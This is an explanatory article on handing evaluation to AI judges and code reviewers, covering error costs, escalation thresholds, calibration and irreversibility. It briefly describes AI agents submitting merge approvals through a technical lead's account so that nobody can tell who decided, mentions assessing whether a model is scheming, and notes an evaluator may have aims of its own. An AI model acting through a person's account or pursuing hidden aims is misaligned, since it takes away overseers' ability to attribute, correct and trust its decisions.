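# Stakes, reversibility and late discovery of errors when evaluation is delegated to AI

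## What does it mean to hand an evaluation to an AI, and what does a mistake cost?

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges something else by scoring, ranking, approving or rejecting it. Most evaluators in use today are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and they work from written instructions about what to look for. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", which *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes as one language model evaluating the outputs of another, typically against criteria such as correctness, relevance and instruction following. The instructions can be simple. For example, a response scores 0 on the helpfulness scale in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) if it is of no use and 4 if it fully meets the spirit of the request. Correctness, complexity and verbosity have their own scales.

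AI evaluators now judge more than chat answers. Software companies use them to review code, and employers use them to sort job applications. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes management software in ride-hailing and logistics that assigns tasks to workers and sets their performance metrics. AI developers use AI systems to monitor other AI systems for signs of bad behaviour. In August 2026, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, extended its AI reviewer Copilot to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026), so one AI can now review code that another wrote.

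### Three evaluators

A developer can train a chat model by having an AI judge compare its answers (example A). The developer asks the model the same question twice, gives both answers to the judge and records which one it picks. That pick is a verdict, meaning an evaluator's judgement on a single case. After many thousands of verdicts, the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

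Example B is an AI reviewer that approves code changes to a live service. Programmers propose a change as a "pull request" and, once it has the required approval, merge it into the main code, which then goes out to users. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes one such reviewer at Vercel, a web-hosting company, in a repository that receives over 400 pull requests a week. A language model reads each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk and go to a human. (Passing a case from the AI evaluator to a human or a stronger evaluator is called escalation.) Changes to styling, documentation and tests count as low risk, and the AI reviewer approves them without a human. The model judges how much a mistake in the change could matter, not whether it contains one. *AI is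 approving our pull requests* describes a more familiar kind of reviewer at Intercom, which makes customer-service software. Separate sub-agents check a change's logic, its safety and its fit with the stated purpose, and the system approves over 19% of pull requests on its own.

An AI assessor that judges whether a new model is safe to deploy (example C) is still partly hypothetical. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches a research programme in which AI agents gradually take over the safety work on their own successors. The programme produces an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the new system is not scheming. A scheming system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the system.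 In the early stage, humans still assemble the assessment while AI agents run experiments and monitor models. Later, the agents increasingly assemble it themselves, and the humans end up reading the results, much as a funding body reads the results of a grant.

### Volume, speed and price

People usually hand evaluation to an AI because there is too much of it to do themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code per engineer grew 200% in a year and that review was the bottleneck. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also says its merges per day grew more than tenfold, and Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites the company's figure of over 30,000 changes a day. Having people read all of those changes closely would require a very large staff.

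Vercel's average time to merge also fell, from 29 hours to 10.9, after the agent began approving changes. Each of the agent's risk assessments costs about $0.054. Anthropic's reviewer sends several agents through each change, takes around 20 minutes, and generally costs $15 to $25, several hundred times as much. A buyer can therefore pay for a more careful verdict, and whether it is worth the money depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

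The human review that these systems replace was often cursory. Vercel found that its engineers had approved over half of all pull requests without a single comment, and 18% in under five minutes. These figures come from a company describing its own product, but they mean an AI reviewer should be compared with the human review that would actually have happened.

### The verdict and the decision

A wrong verdict does harm only through the decisions that people or programs make because of it. For example, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. By default, this assessment only informs the human reader. If an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot's approval counts toward the number a repository requires before merging, and the administrator can limit this to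 chosen files. Even if the model's accuracy stays the same, its mistakes can do more damage once its approvals count.

Companies differ in how much authority they give AI code reviewers. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer comments on nearly every pull request, but people decide whether to approve it. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, lets its AI reviewer approve clean code and block merges when it finds serious problems.

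An evaluator therefore can't be judged by its error rate alone. Suppose it is wrong once in a hundred verdicts. In example A, 100,000 comparisons would contain about 1,000 wrong picks, and training largely averages these out as long as they do not all lean the same way. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a situation like this the low-stakes setting, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much, only the long-run average. In example B, about four of the 400 verdicts each week would be wrong. Most of these would concern a stylesheet or a help page, but occasionally one would concern a change that takes the service down. In example C there is one verdict per model, so the same error rate could mean a one-in-a-hundred chance of releasing a dangerous system, and later correct verdicts would not make up for that. *DeepSurvey* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges of the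 GPT-4 generation agreed with human preferences a little over 80% of the time, which was good enough to be useful in example A.

A decision can also depart from the verdict by accident. During Vercel's trial, one rollback (a return to an earlier version of the software) followed a change that had caused an incident. The AI had rightly labelled the change high risk, but a human reviewer wrongly approved and merged it. Manji reports a different problem at Bashi AI, his London fintech startup, where an engineer who works with AI review agents approved two AI-built changes on one condition. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the condition being met. At the same firm, over two weeks in October 2026, 71 of 263 merges rested only on an approval that an AI agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Neither the platform's records nor the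 agents' transcripts show whether the technical lead or the agent made the decision, so anyone who later traces a fault to one of those merges will be unable to tell whose judgement failed.

### Two kinds of error, and the truth behind them

An evaluator can accept something bad (a false acceptance) or reject something good (a false rejection). These errors seldom do equal harm. If Vercel's classifier wrongly labels a change high risk, an engineer does one unnecessary review, but if it wrongly labels a change low risk, risky code ships unreviewed. Vercel tuned the classifier to err toward high risk, and it flags 93% of changes touching data integrity and 92% of those touching security. Vercel's own definition counts all of these changes as high risk, so even an evaluator tuned for caution misses some.

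Published accuracy figures often cover only one of the two kinds of error, false alarms and missed problems. For example, engineers at Anthropic marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That figure measures false alarms but not missed bugs, because a missed bug produces no finding to mark.

Some AI evaluators are too lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had language models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal and then had GPT-4o, by now an old model, mark the papers. Although GPT-4o was given the criteria and the correct legal analysis, its scores were uniformly higher than the official committee's, and it largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had listed. The two roughly agreed on style and language. If a marker like this decided who passed, it would tend to accept candidates who should fail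 for weak legal reasoning, the most important part of the exam.

Calling a verdict wrong requires ground truth, a correct answer to check it against, which often comes from an expert. In a test described in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a subject expert and an AI judge independently scored the same 100 responses from 0 to 5. They agreed exactly in 55% of cases and came within a point of each other in about 92%, so they differed by two points or more on roughly one response in twelve. Whether those differences are the judge's errors depends on how far one trusts the expert. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) doubts that human scores can always be trusted, because researchers hardly agree on what a human judgement of text quality is or how to collect it. A judge that closely matches human scores may therefore be matching something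 that was never valid. Example B has a firmer ground truth, because code eventually works or breaks in front of users. In example C, the firmest test would be the deployed model's own behaviour, which can be observed only after the decision has taken effect.

### How large, how permanent, how long hidden

Four properties of an error determine most of the harm it does. The stakes are the largest loss that one wrong verdict can cause through the decision based on it. Reversibility is the share of that loss that people can still undo once they know of the error, and what undoing it would take. Discovery delay is the time between the wrong verdict and someone learning that it was wrong. Correction delay is the time from then until someone changes the evaluator or the decision.

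How much harm a mistake does and whether it can be undone are separate questions, and combining them into a single idea of "seriousness" quickly leads to errors. Anthropic's reviewer once flagged a one-line change, of a kind that normally gets quick approval, that would have broken the login of a production service. If the reviewer had missed it, users would have been locked out, which is a large loss, but they would have complained at once and an engineer would have put the old line back. At Intercom, code takes 12 minutes on average to get from merge to production, and a repair can go out about as fast. If an evaluator that clears outgoing customer messages passes one with a wrong delivery date, the harm is trivial, but nobody can unsend the message.

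Other serious errors are hard to notice. If an employer's screening system rejects the best applicant, the employer never sees the work that person would have done, and the applicant rarely learns why. Anthropic's reviewer found a fault in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, that was wiping a store of encryption keys on every synchronisation without any visible sign. The fault was older than the change under review, and the reviewer found it because that change happened to touch the code next to it.

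Late discovery also limits what the success figures from example B can show. Vercel reports that 671 low-risk changes skipped human review and that its engineers reverted none of them, which puts the true revert rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But engineers revert a change when they have noticed something wrong with it, so the count is good evidence about errors that people notice quickly and weak evidence about faults like the one in TrueNAS.

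Engineers can roll back a bad change within minutes, but correcting the AI evaluator that let it through takes longer. Someone has to work out why the evaluator erred and change its instructions, and until then it can repeat the mistake on every similar case. Vercel gives engineers a link for reporting wrong labels, and its team adds confirmed mistakes to the classifier's tests. Getting the classifier's instructions good enough in the first place took about three weeks.

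### Why easy checking is a separate matter

Ease of checking matters when deciding whether to give a task to an AI, and people often argue that it is enough to make the task suitable. It is a separate consideration from the four above. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind list criticality, verifiability and reversibility separately among eleven characteristics that a delegator should weigh before handing over any task, including evaluation. Criticality, which is close to what stakes means here, is how important the task is and how severe the consequences are if it goes badly. Verifiability is high when validating the outcome takes little effort or expense, as with mathematical proofs, and low for open-ended research. Reversibility is the degree to which the effects can be undone.

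The paper's examples of reversibility match the distinction between verdict and decision. It treats drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible, but not sending the email or deleting the database. A flag is a verdict, and deletion is a decision someone may make because of it. The paper recommends stricter limits on liability and authority for irreversible steps like deletion.

A check protects against loss only if it comes before the decision takes effect or if the effect can still be undone. Anyone can verify in a second that a database has been deleted, for example, but without a backup they can't recover it. In example A, by contrast, it may be hard to tell which of two chat answers is better, but a wrong pick hardly matters. Verifiability also doesn't determine how soon an error is discovered, because an outcome that is easy to check can still go unchecked for years.

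The framework makes delegation conditional on precise verification of the outcome. If a task is too subjective or takes too many resources to verify, the delegator should split it into smaller pieces until each can be tested. This requirement is hard to apply to evaluation, since many verdicts are delegated to an AI because no easy test exists. The paper also exempts tasks from the framework's procedures if they have low criticality, high certainty and short duration. These conditions don't include reversibility, so a routine outgoing email could be exempt even though the same paper describes sending an email as irreversible.

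## How sure must an AI evaluator be before its verdict stands?

People often justify leaving a task to an AI by saying that the stakes are low and the AI is nearly certain. A short calculation can show how certain it needs to be, based on how much harm an error would do compared with the effort a review would take.

### The threshold

Let c_l be the cost of having a person review a case, c_w the average loss when a wrong verdict takes effect, and p the probability that the evaluator's verdict is right. If the verdict stands, the expected loss is (1 − p) × c_w. If the case goes to a person who always gets it right, the cost is c_l. Review is better when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, so the verdict should stand only when p is above 1 − c_l/c_w.

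C. K. Chow published this idea in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines that could decline to answer, at a fixed cost, instead of choosing a label. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for two labels, where declining costs c and an error costs 1. The machine should give a label only if that label's probability exceeds 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the probability must exceed 0.8. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, restate the rule for language-model agents in terms of c_l and c_w. They prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of p is accurate.

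Suppose a review costs $20. The table below shows how the threshold rises with the cost of an error. The last column shows how many test cases in a row the evaluator must get right to confirm that it is good enough.

| Cost of a wrong verdict | Threshold | Tolerable error rate | Error-free test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.90 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| $20,000 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
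| $20 million | 0.999999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule to allow separate thresholds for false acceptances and false rejections. If approving a bad code change costs $20,000 and rejecting a good one costs $200, an approval should stand only if the evaluator's confidence is above 0.999, while a rejection can stand above 0.90.

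The calculation leaves out the value of waiting when a loss is permanent. It also assumes that errors are accidental, and they may not be if the evaluator has aims of its own.

### Three million cases without a mistake

The last column of the table comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If an evaluator's true error rate is r, its chance of making no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. That chance falls to about 5% when n reaches 3/r, so an error-free run of n cases shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator needs about 3 million cases without an error, or about 4.7 million if it makes a single error.

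If checking each test case also costs $20, the largest test costs $60 million, three times the loss from the error it is meant to prevent. This ratio is the same in every row, because the test needs 3 × c_w/c_l cases at c_l each, or 3 × c_w in total. A company could recover the $60 million by saving a $20 review on every later verdict that stands, but it would need at least about 3 million more verdicts to break even. A developer who needs one verdict on whether one new model is safe could not recover the cost this way.

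An evaluator can get a perfect score on a test and still fail often on some rare kind of case, because the test measures an average over the cases in it. The test also needs reference answers that are wrong less than once in a million cases, and human experts don't supply answers that reliable.

Ordinary business data supports much lower thresholds. The upper bound on Vercel's revert rate is 0.6%. If a review costs $20, that bound would justify skipping review only where a mistake costs less than about $3,300, even if engineers had reverted every bad change.

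### A reviewer who also makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the human reviewer is never wrong. If the reviewer is wrong at a rate h, escalating a case costs c_l + h × c_w, and the verdict should stand whenever p is above 1 − c_l/c_w − h.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same formula for a junior model that can hand its work to a senior one. When the junior is about to answer, it should hand over instead if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the penalty for handing over and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Shaikh writes only about models, so applying the formula to a human senior is a further step, though the algebra stays the same.

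An AI evaluator can be less sure of its verdict if the human reviewer also makes mistakes, and this matters most when errors are expensive. If the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time, the confidence threshold for a $200 error falls from 0.90 to 0.89, so the acceptable chance of error rises only from 10% to 11%. For a $20 million error, the threshold falls from 0.999999 to just under 0.99, and the acceptable chance of error rises from one in a million to just over 1%. An evaluator that is right 99.5% of the time should then keep the case, because the human would be wrong twice as often.

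That doesn't make the evaluator safe to rely on, because its expected loss is still $100,000 per case, compared with about $200,000 with the human. The rule identifies the cheaper of two options, but both can be far too expensive. When both are, it makes more sense to add a second reviewer, limit the damage an error can do, or not make the decision at all.

Shaikh's formula also assumes that the senior's accuracy doesn't depend on how hard the junior found the case. This is doubtful when the senior is a person, because the cases that confuse an AI evaluator are often ambiguous ones that confuse people too. So h should be measured on escalated cases, not taken from a reviewer's general record.

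### Where models actually escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when language models escalate a decision to a human instead of acting on their own prediction. They used records of real decisions and outcomes, including whether guests kept their hotel bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic and which of two films a user preferred. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. Each model received a case and a hint, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction and then either acted on it or escalated. The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the hint to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

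Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this implicit threshold. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, meaning that, by the fitted line, the model would still escalate more than half of its cases when the hint was perfect.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should be at least 75% sure before its verdict stands. The closest model's threshold was six points away from that, but the researchers had not yet told the models what an error cost, so a different threshold wasn't a mistake in itself. It is more useful to work out what error cost would justify each threshold. A threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and one of 91% is right if it costs about eleven times as much. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano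 with GPT-5-mini would therefore be treating errors as about a fifth as costly as before, probably without anyone noticing.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They scored how often each model made the choice that the rule recommends:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
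| Cost given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost given and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even the best combination got about one choice in eight wrong. The researchers got better results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The fine-tuned model was almost always right, including on film preferences, which it had not seen in training.

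However, this shows only that a model can learn the arithmetic, which was not the hard part. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. On the two datasets they tested this way, its score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at the cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most. The highest cost ratio in the experiment was 50, which needs a threshold of 0.98, so the experiment did not test the much higher thresholds that serious errors require.

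### What overconfidence costs

An evaluator is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to obtain in practice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages hid much of the miscalibration. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

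They also prove that a constant bias in confidence moves the effective threshold by the same amount. Suppose a review costs $20 and an evaluator overstates its confidence by five percentage points. If an error costs $200, the evaluator decides cases without review down to a true probability of being right of 0.85 instead of 0.90. The worst of these has an expected loss of $30, which is $10 more than a review. If an error costs $20,000, the threshold drops from 0.999 to 0.949, and the worst case has an expected loss of $1,020, which is $1,000 more than a review. Shaikh likewise finds that miscalibration limits how well escalation can work, and that confidently wrong answers cause most of the harm.

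### Content moderation at $1.60 of harm per dollar of review

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tried to improve the confidence estimate. They had language models label texts and videos for hate, violence and similar content, and trained a small statistical model to predict whether each label was right. The small model used the language model's probabilities for its possible answers, its stated confidence, and two special answers for missing evidence or an unclear policy. Cases whose labels had a low predicted chance of being right went to a human.

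The best-looking result came from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on a set of English texts. Bachar and colleagues report that the expected cost fell 71%, from $132 with the best simple confidence measure to $38 with their new method, while escalations fell from 331 to 148. But their formula double-counts the saving from each error reviewers catch, because it leaves the cost of that error out of the total and then subtracts it as well. Adding up the cost of reviews and missed errors from the published totals gives about $123 with the new method, $219 with the simple measure and $127 for trusting every label. The new method is therefore much cheaper than the simple one, but only about 3% cheaper than no review at all.

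The savings are small because Bachar and colleagues set the cost of an undetected error at only about 1.6 reviews, based on the business they expect to lose when customers leave. At that cost the threshold is 0.36, so even a label with a 50% chance of being right would be accepted. If an error cost ten reviews, the same escalations would bring the total to about $350, against more than $800 for trusting every label. The method caught roughly 100 of the 150 errors by sending about one case in six to a human, so it could be very useful where errors are expensive, although the 50 it missed would then account for most of the total cost.

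Results on the videos were mixed, and for some models the new method saved nothing compared with the simple measures. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate. In *Act or Escalate?*, more reasoning helped once the models also knew how serious an error would be. The results probably differ because the models in that paper could read their accuracy from the hint, while the moderation models had to judge it for themselves.

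### A cheap judge that passes on its doubts

An AI evaluator can also escalate a case to a stronger AI. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. JEV's verdict stands if the highest probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per verdict.

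On 1,610 pairs of answers held back for testing, with the confidence threshold fixed beforehand at 0.9, JEV decided about 69% of the cases and GPT-6 decided the rest. Together they picked the better answer 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. The researchers then ran a live test on 570 harder pairs, where JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 alone 90.2%. They set stricter thresholds using 100 labelled pairs from each of the two sources. The combination was exactly as accurate as GPT-6, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee.

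JEV's confidence was informative, but even the 2,332 verdicts to which it gave a probability of 1 disagreed with the benchmark's labels 2.2% of the time, and no stricter threshold is possible. If all of these disagreements were JEV's errors, skipping a $20 review would make sense only where an error costs less than about $900. The true error rate is probably lower, because some of the labels are wrong. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of these cases, so escalating them to GPT-6 would have changed almost nothing.

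JEV was also wrong more often at high confidence when the worse answer was the more elaborately written one. Of its verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence, 7.9% were wrong in those cases, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. When JEV had to spot false claims in general prose without a reference text, it agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have filtered out its errors. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, agreed with the labels 56% of the time with an average confidence of 0.96.

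Li and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept accuracy within two points of GPT-6's, rather than basing it on how serious an error would be. They acknowledge that Chow's rule would apply instead if the seriousness of errors were known. The harm done by a two-point loss in accuracy depends on whether the errors fall on trivial cases or on the few that matter. The right setting also varied a lot between tasks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, JEV didn't need to escalate any ordinary chat preferences, but it had to escalate 90% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

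### What a guarantee of human agreement covers

Some methods try to address overconfidence with a mathematical guarantee. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets the user choose a level of agreement with humans, say 90%. Using cases that people have already judged, the method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it calculates a pessimistic estimate of how often the AI judge disagrees with the people, and it stops before that estimate goes above 10%. On new cases, the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence clears the threshold. Cases it declines go to a stronger judge, and the strongest judge can decline too.

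*Trust or Escalate* tested the method in 1,000 runs on pairs of summaries, with 500 human-judged cases for calibration. Agreement with human judgments reached the 90% target in 90.8% of runs, just above the 90% of runs that the guarantee required. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever it reported at least 90% confidence met the target in only 42% of runs. However, the method's coverage, the share of cases that get a verdict, falls as the target rises, from 96.0% at a 70% target to 55.7% at 90% and 28.9% at 95%.

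The guarantee covers only agreement with the majority of human raters. If most raters prefer a fluent but false answer, a judge that prefers it too counts as correct. The guarantee is also an average over the accepted cases that counts all errors equally, so a judge can meet a 90% target while the remaining 10% includes every case where a mistake would be serious. It applies only to new cases that resemble the calibration cases, so it may no longer hold when a company changes its product or its users change their habits.

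Higher stakes would require more calibration data, for the same reason as in the rule of three. With 500 cases and no disagreements, the method could certify agreement of about 99.5% at the confidence level Jung and colleagues use. Certifying 99.9999% would take about 2.3 million human judgements without one disagreement, and people disagree with each other far more often than that.

### Costs that nobody knows, and costs that vary

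The rule needs a figure for c_w, which is often unknown. If the cost is uncertain but has a reasonable average, the formula can use that average, though rare disasters will dominate it. Suppose 99% of errors cost $200 and 1% cost $2 million. The average is about $20,200, so with a $20 review the threshold is 0.999, even though almost every error would cost only $200. A company that estimated c_w from its past errors might not have seen an expensive one yet, and would then set the threshold at 0.90.

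The formula stops being useful if the possible loss has no upper limit. The threshold approaches 1 as c_w grows, and no evaluator can justify complete certainty, so every case goes to a human. But human reviewers can also be wrong, so the possible loss remains unlimited. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* deals with unknown costs by limiting the share of cases that the classifier may decline. This is practical when reviewers have limited time, but the number of errors that get through then depends on staffing.

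Costs also differ from case to case, so a single confidence threshold for a whole system is usually wrong. Suppose human review of a code change costs $20. The AI reviewer is 95% sure about a stylesheet change where a mistake would cost $50, and 99% sure about a payments change where a mistake would cost $100,000. The expected losses are $2.50 and $1,000, so the stylesheet verdict should stand and the payments verdict should go to a human, even though the AI is more confident about payments. Review costs vary too, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) treats the cost of declining to make a prediction as a function of the case.

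The same reasoning helps decide which outputs to review first when reviewers can't check them all. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking AI outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, how much harm they would do, whether a reviewer could do anything about it and how much the review would cost. In its test on public data, when reviewers could check 20% of the outputs, this ranking performed almost the same as ranking by the chance of error alone on one measure of harm. It did better on another measure at every budget, although that result depends on assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can fix.

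Vercel's risk labels are a rough version of a confidence threshold that varies by case. But an AI assigns those labels, so it can also misjudge how serious an error would be.

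## How does irreversibility change the decision to rely on a verdict?

The threshold in the last section is for a single, final choice between letting a verdict stand and having a reviewer replace it. In practice, a company can often wait for more evidence, or act now and change course later. If the decision is irreversible, the company can't change course later, which makes waiting more valuable by an amount that economists worked out in the 1970s.

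### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for environmental decisions, and Claude Henry published it in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in its simplest form. The owner of a tract of land can develop it now, later or not at all, but can't undo development. The owner doesn't yet know whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved, but will find out before the second decision. An owner who waits can then choose the better use, while one who has already built can't switch to preservation if it turns out to be worth more.

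To measure this advantage, Fisher compares two owners who both hold off today. One will choose after learning the answer. The other commits in advance to whichever use looks better on average. If D and P are the future benefits of developing and preserving, and E means the average over everything that might happen, the first owner does better by

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

This gap is the option value, which some economists call quasi-option value. It is never negative, because someone who can choose the better use in each case does at least as well as someone who must make the same choice in every case. It doesn't depend on risk aversion. It gives rise to the irreversibility effect, which is that people who expect to learn more later have a reason to avoid irreversible steps now.

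Suppose an AI evaluator recommends that a company approve a case, and the recommendation is right with probability 0.9. Approving a sound case gains 100, approving a bad one loses 500, and rejecting either gains nothing. Approving now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Waiting costs 10 and reveals whether the case is sound, so the company then approves only sound cases, which is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. Before subtracting the cost of waiting, the option value is 90 − 40 = 50, five times that cost. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

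| Situation | Approve now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Loss is permanent, waiting reveals the truth | 40 | 80 |
| Reversal cuts the loss to 50, waiting reveals the truth | 85 | 80 |
| Loss is permanent, waiting reveals nothing | 40 | 30 |

The evaluator is equally accurate in all three rows, but waiting is the better choice only in the first. Approving now beats waiting only if reversal cuts the loss below 100. Waiting beats an irreversible approval as long as it exposes more than one in five of the bad cases and raises no false alarms. The escalation threshold from the last section gives the same answers for the first two rows if the cost of waiting replaces the cost of review. The evaluator would need to be 98% sure to justify approving now in the first row and 80% sure in the second.

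People often recommend waiting without saying what they expect to learn. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not the owner built. Hanemann (1985) calls this independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption often fails for AI evaluation. An employer learns little about an applicant by delaying the decision for a month, and a developer who holds back a new model can run more tests but can't observe it in use.

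### Epstein's conditions

Arrow and Fisher's result covers all-or-nothing choices, and economists have since argued about choices of degree, such as how much land to pave. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gave the standard condition for these. A decision-maker chooses an amount x today, receives a signal about the future and then makes a second choice. Epstein asks how the best x changes when the signal is more informative, meaning that anyone using it would do at least as well as with the original signal.

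Let J(x, b) be the best average result still available after choosing x, given beliefs b about the future. The slope of J in x is the value of having chosen slightly more x. A more informative signal raises the best x today if this slope is convex in b, and lowers it if the slope is concave. (The slope is convex if its value at the average of two beliefs is never higher than the average of its values at each.) If the slope is neither, the direction depends on the particular signals and probabilities.

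In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn farmland into highway but not back again. Leaving an extra acre unpaved today has value later only if she will want to keep it as farmland. That value is therefore the larger of zero and a quantity that is linear in her beliefs. This makes it convex in her beliefs, so she should pave less today if she expects to learn more.

Another example shows how the effect can fail. Spending money is irreversible, so a saver who expects better information about investments has a reason to save more. But the information also makes her better off on average, so she can afford to spend more now. Her savings rise if her relative risk aversion, a standard measure of dislike of risk, is below 1, fall if it is above 1, and stay the same if it is 1.

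Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that economists conclude too much from such failures. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold without it. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) also concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but finds that it fails when people are unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later, and found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies reducing consumption earlier only if "prudence", a measure of how strongly uncertainty makes a person set resources aside, is more than twice as large as absolute risk aversion.

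These disputes matter little for a plain approval or rejection because, as Epstein proves, the prospect of better information never makes the irreversible step more attractive in an all-or-nothing choice. They matter more for decisions about how much to delegate, such as how much of its hiring a company hands to an AI evaluator whose errors accumulate with use. A company that expects to detect errors better next year, and so to cope better with their consequences, could reasonably hand over more today.

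### The price, the deadline and what remains

Real reversals seldom restore everything. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it if they tried. The price of a reversal, the time available for it and the harm that remains afterwards can all differ, as four decisions that might follow a wrong verdict show:

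| Decision | Price of reversal | Time available | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging a bad code change | Often minutes of an engineer's time | Long, but the price rises as other code builds on the change | Whatever users suffered in the meantime |
| Deleting a database | Restoring a backup and re-entering newer records | As long as the backup exists | Downtime, and any records that nobody can re-enter |
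| Sending a message | A correction or an apology | Seconds, if the system delays delivery | The recipient has read it |
| Publishing a model's weights | No price recovers every copy | Until the first download | Anyone with a copy can go on running and altering it |

(The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.)

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort AI agents' actions into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read information to R4 for actions such as delivering content to outsiders. They set three requirements for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A sent message fails the third requirement even if the sender can delete it from the server.

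Their recovery tests show why a backup may not be enough. An agent edited a text file, another person changed it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file but erased the other person's work. A procedure that compared the versions kept that work if it was in a different paragraph, and left the conflict for someone to resolve if the edits overlapped. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before, but also removed a row that someone had added since. The longer a wrong verdict goes unnoticed, the more later work is likely to be lost when it is reversed.

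Even familiar undo commands don't always restore everything. Git, the software most programmers use to record changes to code, has a documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes). In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, it did not restore all the information about a merge that had been in progress. The researchers ran small tests on synthetic files, chosen to probe particular weak points, so the results don't show how often undo fails.

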